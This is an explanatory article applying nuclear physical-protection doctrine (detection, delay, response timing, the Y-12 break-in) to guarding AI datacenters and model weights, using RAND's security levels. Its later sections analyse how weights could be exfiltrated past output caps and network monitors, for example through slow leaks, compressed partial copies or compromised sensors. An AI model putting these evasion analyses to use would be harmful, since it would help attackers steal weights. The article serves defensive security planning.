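# Deter, detect, delay, respond: physical protection doctrine applied to AI datacenters and model weights

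## The doctrine: an attack as a race against time

Physical protection uses people, procedures and equipment to guard a site against theft and sabotage. Its theory developed around nuclear plants, much of it at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory in New Mexico. By 2007, Sandia had run its international training course on the subject twenty times. The same theory applies to the datacenters of AI companies, which now hold model weights that a foreign intelligence service might go to great trouble to steal.

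The asset to protect is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model without its owner's restrictions. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, explains why it focuses on weights rather than a developer's other assets. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. Weights are also easier to guard than know-how, because an engineer can memorise an architecture but not terabytes of numbers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* draws the same contrast, since ideas about how to train models are scattered across code, documents and conversations and can't be secured in one place.

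RAND sorts possible thieves into five categories of operational capacity. OC1 covers amateurs, OC2 professionals looking for easy targets, OC3 cybercrime syndicates and insiders, OC4 the ordinary operations of leading state-grade hacking institutions, and OC5 the top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions. Each category includes the capacities of the ones below it. Five security levels match the categories, from SL1, the protection a system needs against OC1, to SL5, the protection it needs against OC5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes SL5 as a posture that could plausibly thwart OC5 operations. Most of the 38 ways of stealing weights on RAND's list involve computers, suppliers or corrupted staff, but the list also includes slipping past door controls, an armed break-in and a military takeover. Nuclear engineers developed their doctrine to stop intruders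 on foot.

### Detection, delay and response

Sandia Laboratories' *A Systematic Approach to the Conceptual Design of Physical Protection Systems* (1978) listed four functions of an effective system: detection, delay, response and deterrence. It then set deterrence aside, and the later training material also leaves it out of its calculations, because nobody can measure it. The other three functions apply once someone has decided to attack.

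Detection means sensing an intrusion and confirming that the alarm is real. A sensor trips, a signal travels to an alarm station, and an operator looks at the camera and decides whether the cause is an intruder or something harmless, such as wind. An alarm doesn't count as a detection until the operator has decided, a rule Sandia National Laboratories (2024) states as "no assessment = no detection". The probability of detection is therefore the product of the probabilities of sensing, transmission and correct assessment. If each is 0.9, the probability of detection is only about 0.73. A chart in Sandia National Laboratories' *Critical Components of the Physical Protection System* (2013) shows the probability falling as the gap between alarm and assessment grows, presumably because the intruder has more time to leave the camera's view.

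Delay is the time that obstacles add to an attack. Fences, walls, locked cages and distance all add delay, and some sites can also release foams, smoke or irritants on command. Delay is measured in seconds and is shorter than most people would guess. The exercise data in Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007) give attackers on foot with explosives ten seconds to climb a fence, 45 seconds to get through a metal security door five centimetres thick, and two minutes to get through thirty centimetres of reinforced concrete. These figures are for teaching, but they show that a wall alone doesn't keep attackers out.

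Response has two parts, interruption and neutralisation. Interruption means that enough responders are in position before the attacker finishes. Neutralisation means that they then defeat the attacker, who surrenders, flees, or is captured or killed. Response time starts at the alarm and is longer than the guards' drive to the site, because it also includes the operator's assessment, the call to the guards, the time they need to arm themselves and start their vehicles, and their deployment on arrival.

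The order of these functions matters as much as their quality. Suppose a wall takes an hour to cut through and has no sensor. The attacker gets inside before the guards know to respond, so the hour doesn't help the defender, except perhaps by deterring someone less patient. If the same wall has a reliable sensor on its outer face, the guards have the whole hour to respond. This is why the rule is that delay counts only after detection. The converse failure, a good camera system with nothing solid behind it, is just as common in badly planned sites. The cameras record the theft, but the guards don't have time to stop it.

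### The timing test

*Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013) combines detection, delay and response in a single test, called timely detection. The response time must be shorter than the time the attacker still needs to finish the task after first being detected. A site can fail this test by detecting the attacker too late, delaying them too little, or having guards who respond too slowly.

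The critical detection point is the last point on the attacker's path where detection still leaves the responders enough time. An analyst finds it by working backwards from the target, adding up the delays until the sum exceeds the response time, and then taking the nearest sensor further out. A sensible attacker moves quietly up to this point, even if that takes longer, because an alarm could still ruin the attack. After that, an alarm would come too late for the responders, so the attacker moves as fast as possible. This is why Sandia National Laboratories' *Basics of Physical Protection Systems* (2010) advises placing detection toward the perimeter and delay near the target, and tells designers to expect stealth until the first detection and force afterwards.

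The probability of interruption, P(I), follows from the same division. If the sensors up to and including the critical detection point detect the attacker with probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₖ, then

P(I) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

Each bracket is the chance that one sensor misses the attacker. The attacker escapes interruption only if every timely sensor misses, so the formula multiplies the brackets. It leaves out sensors beyond the critical detection point, however good they are. Multiplying the brackets assumes that the sensors fail independently, which is optimistic if they share a power supply or if one tired operator watches all the screens.

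### A worked example

The following example uses a hypothetical site, where an attacker wants to steal the drives that hold a model's weights. Each sensor may miss the attacker, but if it detects them, it does so when they start to breach the barrier.

| Step | Time needed | Chance of detection at the start | Attacker's time remaining at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 10 s | 0.5 | 400 s |
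| Yard | 30 s | none | 390 s |
| Building door | 60 s | 0.8 | 360 s |
| Server cage | 120 s | 0.9 | 300 s |
| Removal of drives | 180 s | none | 180 s |

If the guards need 330 seconds to respond, an alarm at the fence or the building door gives them enough time, but an alarm at the cage leaves only 300 seconds, so they arrive 30 seconds late. The door is therefore the critical detection point. The cage sensor is the best on the site, but it doesn't count because its alarm comes too late, so P(I) = 1 − (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.90. If the response time falls to 280 seconds, the guards can also respond to the cage alarm in time, and P(I) = 1 − (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.99. Responding 50 seconds faster thus reduces the attacker's chance of working undisturbed from 10% to 1%.

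The owner could have achieved the same improvement without changing the guards' response by adding a little over thirty seconds of delay at the cage or around the drives. Another thirty seconds at the fence would have changed nothing, because that delay would come before the sensors whose alarms left the guards too little time.

The result also depends heavily on where a sensor sits relative to its barrier. Sandia National Laboratories assumes in its worked example that detection comes at the end of each delay, after the attacker has broken through. Under that more cautious assumption, the invented site does far worse. With a 330-second response, only detection at the fence comes early enough to count, and P(I) is 0.50. With a 280-second response, P(I) rises to 0.90.

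In Sandia's example, a saboteur is heading for a pump, the response takes 120 seconds, and P(I) is 0.64. The instructors then cut the response to 40 seconds, increase the time the saboteur needs at the pump from 20 seconds to 50, and raise the detection probability at the outer door from 0.6 to 0.9. Together these changes raise P(I) to 0.9973, and the instructors remark that the site probably does not need all three. The faster response alone raises P(I) to about 0.89, adding the extra delay at the pump brings it to 0.99, and the better door sensor then adds less than one percentage point.

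P(I) moves in jumps because a sensor either detects the attack early enough for guards to respond in time or does not. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, introduced a method simple enough for a hand-held programmable calculator. Its later form lets delays vary around their averages, along with response times, which vary in practice. It also includes the probability that the alarm reaches the responders. In the textbook appendix *EASI Model*, the probability of an alarm is the probability of detection times the probability of communication. If a single radio link carries every alarm at the invented site and works 95% of the time, the 0.90 drops to 0.855.

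Arriving is not winning. The effectiveness of the whole system is

P(E) = P(I) × P(N)

where P(N) is the probability of neutralisation, given that interruption has happened. With P(I) at 0.90 and guards who win four fights in five, P(E) is 0.72. Evans, Byrum and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Protection Recommendations for Small Modular Reactor Facilities*, estimate P(N) as the share of simulated or exercised engagements that the responders win, and note that training and morale resist estimation.

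The product is a sound definition, but calculating it from separate estimates can mislead, because both factors have to describe the same attack. Guards who arrive one by one may interrupt a raid and then lose the fight. One shortcut is to compute P(I) for a path, take P(N) from a crude separate model and multiply the two. Sandia's 2007 slides call this method "now-discredited" but still teach it, because the alternative, a detailed simulation of each attack, is impractical in a classroom.

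### Every path, and a stated attacker

An attacker can enter a real building through ducts, roofs, loading bays and emergency exits as well as the front door. Analysts map these routes on an adversary sequence diagram, which shows the site as a series of areas around the target, with every way of crossing from one to the next. A typical facility has hundreds of paths to the target. A thief may leave by a different route from the one used to enter, so for theft the number of complete paths is the square of the number of paths in.

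Balanced protection requires every one of these paths to pass the timing test. The site's score is that of its worst path, and Sandia National Laboratories (2015) makes the conservative assumption that the attacker can find it. Suppose the invented datacenter also has a loading dock, whose door has the same sensor as the main door but takes 20 seconds to breach instead of 60. An alarm there leaves 320 seconds, but the guards need 330. Only the fence sensor counts on that path, so the P(I) of the entire site is 0.50. Spending money on the main door cannot raise that figure until the dock is fixed.

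The attacker's tactics can also change the delay and the chance of detection along a path. In one of Sandia's variations on the pump example, the saboteur uses a stolen credential at the outer door. Getting through the door then takes 20 seconds instead of 84, but the assumed chance of detection there rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and P(I) rises to 0.91. The faster entry doesn't help the saboteur, because the time remaining after the door is ample for the guards to respond in either case.

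All these numbers depend on who is attacking. A door that delays a burglar for ten minutes may delay a team with explosives for only a few seconds. The design basis threat specifies the numbers, skills and equipment of the attacker that the site must be built to defeat. For nuclear power plants, the regulator typically sets it together with intelligence and law-enforcement agencies, according to Evans and colleagues. In 1978, Sandia Laboratories wanted designers to consider attributes including the attacker's weapons, explosives, means of transport, knowledge of the plant and willingness to die.

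RAND's operational capacity (OC) categories serve a similar purpose, since a defender using them must specify the attacker before choosing the defence. They are coarser, though, because they combine funding, expertise, staff, prior access and infrastructure into one scale. An engineer who knows that the attacker is OC5 still does not know how many people will come over the fence or what they will be carrying. Passing the test against one specified attacker also does not show how badly the site would fail against a slightly stronger one, so the 1978 report recommended testing designs against a range of threats.

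### Denial and containment

When an attack is complete depends on the attacker's goal. A saboteur finishes at the target, so the defender needs a strategy of denial. Evans and colleagues distinguish denial of access, which keeps intruders out of the target area, from denial of task, which lets them in but stops them before they complete the damage. Denial of access suits targets that an intruder could wreck within moments of reaching them. It costs more because the responders have less time, and Evans and colleagues think nuclear plants have often applied it too conservatively.

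A thief who reaches the target still has to escape with it. For the theft of nuclear material from research reactors, the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Response Forces and Protective Strategy* (2025) makes containment the primary strategy. Responders cover the exits and keep the thieves from using their vehicles while local police set up roadblocks. If containment fails, the next step is to find and recover the material. The agency's illustrative definition counts a theft as successful only once the material is outside the protected area.

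The race therefore includes the thief's escape. A training example from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, another American nuclear laboratory, assumes a response time of 100 seconds and works backwards from the fence. The thief needs 10 seconds to get over the fence, 30 to cross the ground to it, 10 to leave by the emergency exit and 60 to free the material from its tie-downs. This takes 110 seconds in total, so an alarm when the thief starts on the tie-downs leaves the responders 10 seconds to spare.

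The invented datacenter gains in the same way. If the thief needs 50 seconds to carry the drives back across the yard and over the fence, an alarm at the cage leaves the guards 350 seconds instead of 300. They need 330, so they now arrive in time, and P(I) rises from 0.90 to 0.99 without any new equipment. This gain depends entirely on the thief having something to carry, and a thief who copies a file may not.

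### Defence in depth and the NIST functions

People often confuse the doctrine with defence in depth, RAND's term for multiple layers of security controls that provide redundancy in case some fail. Sandia's designers want layers too, partly because each one forces the attacker to prepare more and adds another chance of a mistake. But more layers don't necessarily help with the timing test, which checks whether the defences would give responders enough time if every component worked perfectly. Two more excellent alarms on the racks inside the invented server cage would deepen the defence, but with a 330-second response P(I) would stay at 0.90.

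The Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) can cause a similar confusion, because two of its six functions are "detect" and "respond". The others are govern, identify, protect and recover. The functions cover all of an organisation's continuing security work, from assigning responsibility to restoring systems after a breach, rather than the stages of a single intrusion. Delay is not a separate function, so a company could do respectable work under all six without timing how long its doors withstand an attack. RAND drew on the framework but arranged its own security measures by categories specific to AI, with an appendix that maps them to NIST's.

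## Guards, barriers and alarms at AI datacenters

RAND lists guards, locks and inspections for each security level, but it doesn't sort them into detection, delay and response. From SL3 upwards, it gives physical measures the NIST code for asset management, part of the "identify" function, so armed guards at SL5 have the same code as reporting lost devices. The sorting in this table is therefore an interpretation.

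| Function | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Frequent sweeps for intruders (e.g. hourly) and routine sweeps for unauthorised devices (e.g. monthly) | People and electronic systems watching every access route; a log of every entry | Nobody alone with the system; frequent hardware inspections (e.g. weekly) for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables |
| Delay | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every path from public space to the machines | No entry for one or two people without further approval; no phones, laptops or USB sticks in or near the protected area | Antennae, ports and wireless modules physically removed or disabled |
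| Response | Guards from the developer or a high-end security firm, unless locks alone protect the site | More guarding than at SL3 | Multiple armed guards at all times |

Some measures could fit in more than one row. The device ban, for instance, takes away an impostor's tools and makes any phone a reason for alarm.

The delay row specifies no times. Two metal security doors would satisfy the SL3 rule, but in Sandia's teaching data, a team with explosives needs only 45 seconds to get through each one. Most SL3 attackers are hackers and insiders, although RAND also includes well-resourced terrorist groups. SL4 and SL5 keep the two-door rule and add guards and approvals, but no minimum delay. The response row is even vaguer, since "multiple armed guards" doesn't specify how many will come or how soon.

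Hourly sweeps are weak protection against a fast attack. In the worked example of the stolen drives, the attack lasts 400 seconds and the guards need 330, so a sweep has to find the thieves in their first 70 seconds. If the thieves strike at a random point in the hour, the chance of a sweep finding them in time is about one in fifty. Sweeps make more sense against someone who walks in during the day and hides, or who leaves a device behind. If each inspection finds whatever is there, a device planted at a random time lasts about two weeks on average with monthly inspections, and three or four days with weekly ones.

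RAND asks for tests as well as equipment. At SL3, specialists try to get into the building, and at SL4 the testers must have a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services. Such a team could measure how long the doors delay an intruder and how long the guards take to respond, which RAND's lists don't specify.

### Independent layers

RAND also asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer is independent if the security team believes it would hold even after an attacker had completely undermined all the others. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, the whole system fails the test, even if the other layers would have stopped the attack.

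Each barrier in a row only has to delay the attacker, as the fence in the worked example does for 10 seconds. An independent layer has to stop the attacker by itself, which no door can do against someone with enough time and tools. Three fences together are probably not even one independent layer. Encryption might count as one if the key never leaves a tamper-resistant chip, because a burglar who got through every door and took the drives still couldn't read them.

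If each security layer has a 10% chance of failing against a certain attacker, and the failures are independent, the chance that every layer fails is 1% with two layers, 0.01% with four, and one in a hundred million with eight. The figure for eight isn't believable, because layers share administrators, suppliers and software, and one bribed administrator might open several at once. RAND's argument for eight layers is qualitative. It says that the most capable states keep finding unknown software flaws and unexpected routes, so the defender needs many layers in reserve.

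The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed widely about the upper security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. However many layers a site has, they need alarms, because without them an attacker with years to work can defeat the layers one at a time.

### Red Zones and alarm times

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets response times and bases its facility rules on ICD 705, the US directive on rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Any machine with a network path to protected models must be in a Red Zone, an enclosure whose walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. The standard forbids windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through mantraps, which are small vestibules with two interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must be present at all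 times. Sensors cover every entry point and detect motion inside. Fences and controlled areas around the zone can help guards notice an intruder earlier.

Red Zones also have shielding that keeps radio signals in, so that a spy outside can't reconstruct data from the equipment's emissions. The timing test doesn't cover this kind of spying because the spy never crosses a barrier.

Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if the protected material is in open storage, where it is accessible outside containers. They have 15 minutes if staff lock the material in government-approved containers whenever the room is empty.

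In the worked example, P(I) is 0.90 with a 5-minute response. Alarms at the fence and the building door give the guards more than 300 seconds, but an alarm at the server cage gives them exactly 300, so they arrive just as the thief finishes. If they were one second faster, P(I) would be 0.99. With a 15-minute response, P(I) is zero because the whole attack takes less than seven minutes. To get back to 0.90, the owner would need to add more than nine minutes of delay at the cage or the drives. The longer response time comes with a requirement for locked containers because they have to supply this delay.

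Datacenters don't fit this scheme neatly. Racks that train or run a model around the clock need power, cooling and network cables, so staff can't lock them in a safe at night as they could a spare drive. The 5-minute rule is presumably the one that applies to the machine halls.

One guard who reaches the door in four minutes meets the 5-minute rule but may be unable to stop four thieves. The Standard also has the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit the facility, and doesn't require an outside body to certify it.

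### The break-in at Y-12

In 2012, the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, which stores uranium for American nuclear weapons, had much of what these lists require. It had fences with sensors, cameras, armed guards and armoured vehicles, and it planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. Early on 28 July, three protesters cut through three fences and defaced the building that holds the uranium. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes how they reached the building.

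The sensors worked, and the guards knew at once that several alarms had gone off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. An officer inside the building searched with a swivelling camera, which the rules didn't allow for this purpose, and missed the protesters even though they were in the picture. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the protesters hammering on the wall assumed they were maintenance workers. A fixed camera that covered the area had been out of service for about six months.

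*Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the American watchdog group POGO, says that a single guard came to investigate 20 minutes later and that false alarms were routine. The first officer to arrive noticed the protesters only when they walked up to the patrol vehicle to surrender.

Sandia doesn't count an alarm as a detection unless someone assesses it. Y-12 had good sensing and almost no assessment, so its probability of detection that night was close to zero. An evaluation two months earlier had indicated a high probability of detecting intruders, but the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General noted that it covered only the alarm system. Staff tested whether equipment sent a signal, but not whether all its features worked. Delay was also weaker than planned because the government had dropped an extra barrier during construction. Some officials blamed the budget, while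 another thought the building was strong enough without the barrier.

Before the break-in at Y-12, the site's quarterly reports were positive, but they relied on the contractors' assessments of themselves. Senior officials considered Y-12 one of the better sites in the nuclear weapons complex. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General reported that, after the break-in, an inspector found a test for the guards in a guard official's vehicle the day before some of them were due to take it.

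The incident shows that a site can own the right equipment, receive good ratings and still fail to respond. An AI company that accredits its own Red Zones could make the same mistake. An unannounced drill, timed from the first alarm until enough guards are in position, would be better evidence of its ability to respond than an inventory of cameras. Because the protesters never got inside the building, the incident didn't test the walls or show whether the guards could have won a fight.

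### Relying on responders from outside

A datacenter with only a few guards would need the police or another armed team to come from elsewhere. Evans, Parks and colleagues (2021), in *U.S. Domestic Small Modular Reactor Security by Design*, modelled this arrangement for an imaginary nuclear plant near Portland, Oregon. Some companies that design small reactors argue that their plants are safe enough to do without an armed force on site, which would save money. The modelled plant therefore had a few guards to handle searches and alarms, and relied on an armed team 30 minutes away. The modelled attackers were saboteurs with explosives and information about the plant from an insider.

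The first design, based on current US regulations but with fewer guards, had a 99% probability of detecting the attackers and zero probability of interrupting them. The response team was half an hour away, while the attackers needed about 12 minutes to wreck the backup batteries and 25 minutes to sabotage a reactor.

The researchers then added walls, mantraps, concrete blocks behind the roll-up doors, and systems that fill rooms with smoke and coat surfaces with a slippery liquid. In training exercises, smoke and liquid together had lengthened a 30-second task to 76 seconds. After three rounds of upgrades, sabotaging a reactor took 1,729 seconds, which was 71 seconds less than the response time, so P(I) for the reactor was still zero. One more wall raised the time to 2,345 seconds and P(I) to 100%. The researchers then had to add a second emergency exit, which changed the attackers' routes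 and required more doors and hallways. After these changes, P(I) was at least 99% for every target.

The researchers also simulated the fights, running each combination 100 times. The table shows how many times the responders won when the attackers went from one target to the next.

| Number of attackers | 30-minute response | 30-minute response, plus two armed guards on site | 60-minute response |
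|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99 | 99 | 96 |
| 5 | 93 | 97 | 95 |
| 6 | 78 | 88 | 85 |
| 7 | 65 | 74 | 67 |
| 8 | 41 | 61 | 59 |

The outside team had eight members in every case. With a 30-minute response, it was almost certain to arrive in time, so the fall from 99 wins to 41 reflects its lower chances of winning the fight. Two guards in hardened positions helped considerably against the larger groups of attackers, partly by delaying them until the outside team arrived.

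The responders did better against eight attackers when they took an hour to arrive than when they arrived sooner. To release radiation, the attackers had to wreck several systems, which took nearly two hours. When the slower team arrived, some attackers were busy with the equipment and others were standing guard, so the responders could fight a few at a time. A thief stealing model weights needs only one complete copy and can then leave, so datacenter operators shouldn't conclude that a slow response is safe.

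These results come from one hypothetical plant, and the simulation assumed that both sides were equally well trained. But they are based on a time for every door and a simulation of every fight, while the SL5 Standard's figures of 5 and 15 minutes are draft targets. An analyst would need a datacenter's barrier times, sensor performance and drill records to produce comparable results. Developers have good reason to keep this information secret, and RAND's SL4 measures include treating details of weight security as sensitive. Outsiders therefore need an independent inspector with access to the records to find out whether a site would pass the timing test.

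### Practice in late 2026

Operators still lack an established security standard for AI datacenters. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used security standards with the needs of datacenters that train frontier models. It found that the standards work well in the settings they were written for, which don't include AI training. Developers therefore either treat their sites as traditional datacenters or improvise.

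Some of the gaps concern physical protection. Outside classified buildings, for example, current standards rarely recommend enough protection against leaking signals. The Foundation for American Innovation also points out that containing an intrusion can mean losing expensive computing time, which complicates the decision to act. An operator who hesitates over that cost delays the response, as a slow guard would.

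The research group IAPS came to a similar view after consulting 21 security experts. Its paper *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* says AI datacenters are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, and calls for a standard that starts with current best practice and becomes stricter in stages. The SL5 Standard is an early attempt at the strictest stage. Its first draft appeared in March 2026 and mostly covers measures that companies must plan years in advance.

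There is little public information about the developers' own security. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of the task force behind the SL5 Standard, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were well below the rest. This was a personal estimate from May 2025 and may be out of date. If it is still roughly right, developers have much of the physical work left to do. An ordinary cloud provider's datacenter satisfies RAND's guarding rule for SL2, but RAND suspects that SL4 is beyond a standard cloud service, partly because the developer's hardware needs at least a separate room.

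The SL5 task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. This is possible only if suitable buildings already exist. Companies are building datacenters at an unprecedented rate, and IAPS warns that some security features must be built in from the start.

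## When the target can be copied

A thief who copies model weights over a network doesn't cross a yard or break down a door, so it isn't obvious that the timing test still applies. The test rests on four premises:

1. The attack takes time at points where the defender can see it.
2. The defender sees it early enough.
3. Responders can stop the rest of the attack.
4. What the thief has already taken is useless or recoverable.

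Uranium theft fits these premises fairly well. The thief has to get the material past sensors and guards, a few grams aren't enough for a bomb, and police can seize the uranium and return it.

Physical protection doctrine fits model weights in an ordinary datacenter less well. Copying a one-terabyte model (8 trillion bits) over an uncapped link of 10 gigabits a second takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. The thieves in the worked example needed only 400 seconds to steal the drives, so copying isn't necessarily faster than a break-in, but it is harder to notice. Datacenters move terabytes for ordinary reasons, and copying leaves the original in place, so the defender may discover the theft late or never.

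Stopping an attack in progress is easier at an AI datacenter than at a nuclear site, because an operator can cut a network link in seconds without sending anyone. This helps only while the copy of the weights is incomplete. Once a thief has a complete, readable copy, nobody can recall it. Police could seize the computer that holds it and still not know how many other copies exist.

By 2024, RAND knew of one leading model that had permanently leaked, and arguably a second. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Both leaks apparently began with people the companies had given access to, so they reveal little about how well a developer can stop outsiders. So few known leaks are also weak evidence that thefts are rare. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-priority state attacks they knew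 of had never become public.

### Output caps as delay

An output cap is the digital form of delay. It limits how much data can leave a protected system in a given time, so a thief who has defeated every other defence still has to wait. The table applies the caps in RAND's security levels to a 1 TB model.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to take the whole model | Time to take a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
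| None (10 Gbit/s link) | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| SL3: 1% of the weights' size a year | 100 years | 10 years |
| SL4: 5% of the weights' size a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5: 50 GB a month | 20 months | 2 months |

The SL3 cap is the lowest, but it applies only to letting researchers run their own code on the weights, and it is one of several options for doing that. The SL4 cap covers every network connection out of the protected system, and hardware enforces it, for example through cables with limited bandwidth. RAND offers 5% as an example and says that setting the threshold accurately needs more research.

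SL5 keeps the SL4 cap and adds a limit of 50 GB a month on everything that leaves a completely isolated network, including drives and paper documents. For a 1 TB model, the new limit is twelve times the SL4 cap, and the two are equal only for a 12 TB model. The other rules on removing data probably matter more. Several people must approve each removal, and removals should be rare. Each disc or drive can hold at most a hundredth of the weights (10 GB for a 1 TB model), so a thief would need ten full ones to take a tenth of the model.

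A tenth of the data might be enough because thieves don't need a perfect copy. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, but a copy with only 4 bits per weight still performs decently. The Mistral copy that leaked was compressed this way. Many models are also mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few for each piece of text. RAND thinks a quarter of such a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities. If a thief could exploit both shortcuts, a sixteenth of the data would be enough, and the 20 years under the SL4 cap would shrink to 15 months. RAND expects people to find more shortcuts and advises developers to discount a model's size by at least a factor of ten.

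The leading American developers don't publish the sizes of their models. In 2024, RAND put some frontier models at 1 TB or more and expected them to grow. Kimi K2, a freely downloadable model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, or roughly 1 TB at 8 bits each. A larger model takes no longer to steal if the cap on outgoing data is a percentage of the model's size, but it does take longer under a fixed limit. At 50 GB a month, copying out a 5 TB model would take more than eight years.

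Small models are harder to protect this way. If a 20 GB model were dangerous enough to guard, a thief could copy it out in twelve days without exceeding the SL5 limit. Capping output at 5% of the model's size a year would stretch the theft to 20 years, but it would also limit the model to about five words of text a second, making it nearly useless to its owner. RAND accepts that caps may stop being workable if much smaller models become dangerous.

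The experts whom RAND interviewed argued heatedly about caps. Some considered them extremely useful and thought they would barely affect legitimate users, while others thought they wouldn't work and would severely harm legitimate use. The effect on legitimate use seems to depend on what the model is for. For a 1 TB model, a cap of 5% of the model's size per year allows about 1.6 kilobytes of output a second, or roughly 260 words of plain text. A research group might manage with that, but a popular chatbot would need more because it writes for many thousands of people at once.

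A company could serve more people by running copies of the model in separate protected systems, each with its own allowance. But an attacker inside ten of these systems could take a different tenth of the weights from each, which would cut the time needed to steal them all from 20 years to two.

### Slow leaks and protracted theft

Nuclear security specialists distinguish abrupt theft from protracted theft, in which someone repeatedly removes small amounts until there is enough for a weapon. Each removal may be too small to set off an alarm at the exit, so sites also keep accounts of their material, measure the stock regularly and investigate any shortage. Protracted theft is mainly a concern with insiders, because an outsider can't easily break in every week. But an outsider with hidden access to a computer network can return as often as an employee.

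A leak under an output cap resembles protracted theft because the first small pieces are probably useless. RAND says it isn't clear that 1% of the weights would be worth anything to a thief. So the defender can miss the start of the leak and still stop the theft in time, if someone notices before the thief has enough of the weights to be useful. In the timing test, the critical detection point comes just before the last useful piece leaves.

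Suppose a developer checks its outgoing traffic every month, and each check has a 10% chance of revealing a leak. If the thief needs two years to take a tenth of the model, the chance that at least one of the 24 checks reveals the theft is 1 − 0.9²⁴, or about 92%. Without a cap on outgoing traffic, the theft takes minutes and is over before the next check.

Stock-taking can't detect the theft of weights, because nothing is missing after a copy. The developer has to measure what leaves and keep a running total over months. But models lose value faster than uranium. If the developer switches to a newly trained model after a year, the pieces a thief has copied from the old one don't help complete the new one. If an update changes only a few of the weights, those pieces would still be useful. Even an outdated model could be dangerous if it had harmful abilities.

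The strength of this defence depends on whether the monthly checks are independent. An attacker with a way out that the developer doesn't know about may pass the twenty-fourth check as easily as the first. RAND writes that most hacking campaigns by advanced, persistent groups go undiscovered for years. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* plans for attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Such an attacker could wait two years to get a tenth of a model, so a developer relying on the SL4 cap also needs a good chance of finding the intrusion within that time.

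### Noticing a leak and stopping it

Detection starts with monitoring network traffic. From SL3 upwards, RAND recommends automatic alerts for jumps in outgoing data, unusually long connections and large amounts of unreadable model output. The monitoring software has to add up activity across sessions and users, because a patient thief could spread a leak over hundreds of accounts.

SL4 is stricter and requires every communication to match one of a small set of known uses. Anything else raises an alert, and staff decide whether it is a new legitimate use or a breach. Sandia's rule that an alarm doesn't count until someone has assessed it also applies here. Staff can assess alerts properly only if there aren't too many, so a system that carries few kinds of traffic is easier to guard.

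Developers can also place a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee uses, so that any attempt to open it raises an alert. RAND includes such decoys at SL3 but says many experts think they are ineffective. A decoy is most likely to catch someone who is still searching the network, since a thief who already knows where the real weights are has no reason to open it.

At SL4, developers also plant test software inside the protected system. The software keeps trying to copy itself and contact an outside computer, and if it succeeds, the system has a leak. Human testers start from the server that holds the weights and look for less obvious ways out. These tests are more demanding than the ones at Y-12, where staff checked whether the alarm equipment sent a signal, but they still can't rule out a route that no tester has thought of.

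Once staff confirm a leak, they can cut the link and suspend the accounts involved. A cap on the link gives them time to make this decision. Under the SL4 cap, a day's delay lets out about 137 megabytes of a 1 TB model, or 0.014% of it. Over an uncapped link, the whole model could leave before staff reach the right manager, so the cut-off would have to be automatic.

SL4 also delays software changes. Nobody can approve a change to the code that controls access to the weights until at least 24 hours after it is proposed. The proposal alerts reviewers, and the wait gives several of them time to object before an attacker gets through, much as a wall with a sensor on its outer face gives guards time to respond.

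Encryption can make stolen weights useless, because a thief can't read the encrypted file without the key, which the operator can withhold or destroy. In confidential computing, one of the SL4 measures, a protected part of the chip generates the decryption key, never releases it, and runs only approved code. But the chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an attacker who captures them while they're decrypted doesn't need the key. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on AI chips didn't protect against physical attacks. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, commercial products still excluded such attacks from their protections in 2026.

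Responders also need a plan. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts which security work should come first. Plans for responding to AI security incidents ranked third for cost-effectiveness, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth for importance. Both were listed as work the field still has to do.

### Alarms and locks that are computers

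Most digital alarms and locks are programs, so an attacker may be able to reprogram them, which an intruder can't do to a fence. For example, an attacker who controls the machine that counts outgoing data can change the count. One successful hack may remove both the delay and the alarm, so multiplying the failure probabilities of separate sensors, which assumes they fail independently, can badly overstate the chance of stopping the attack.

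For this reason, SL4 puts the most important controls into hardware. It limits the bandwidth of the cables and requires connections to pass through specialised chips that can't run arbitrary programs. Monitoring records travel over a one-way link to a separate network, where the attacker can't edit them. A capable state might still tamper with this hardware before delivery, but a hacker abroad can't easily alter it once it is installed.

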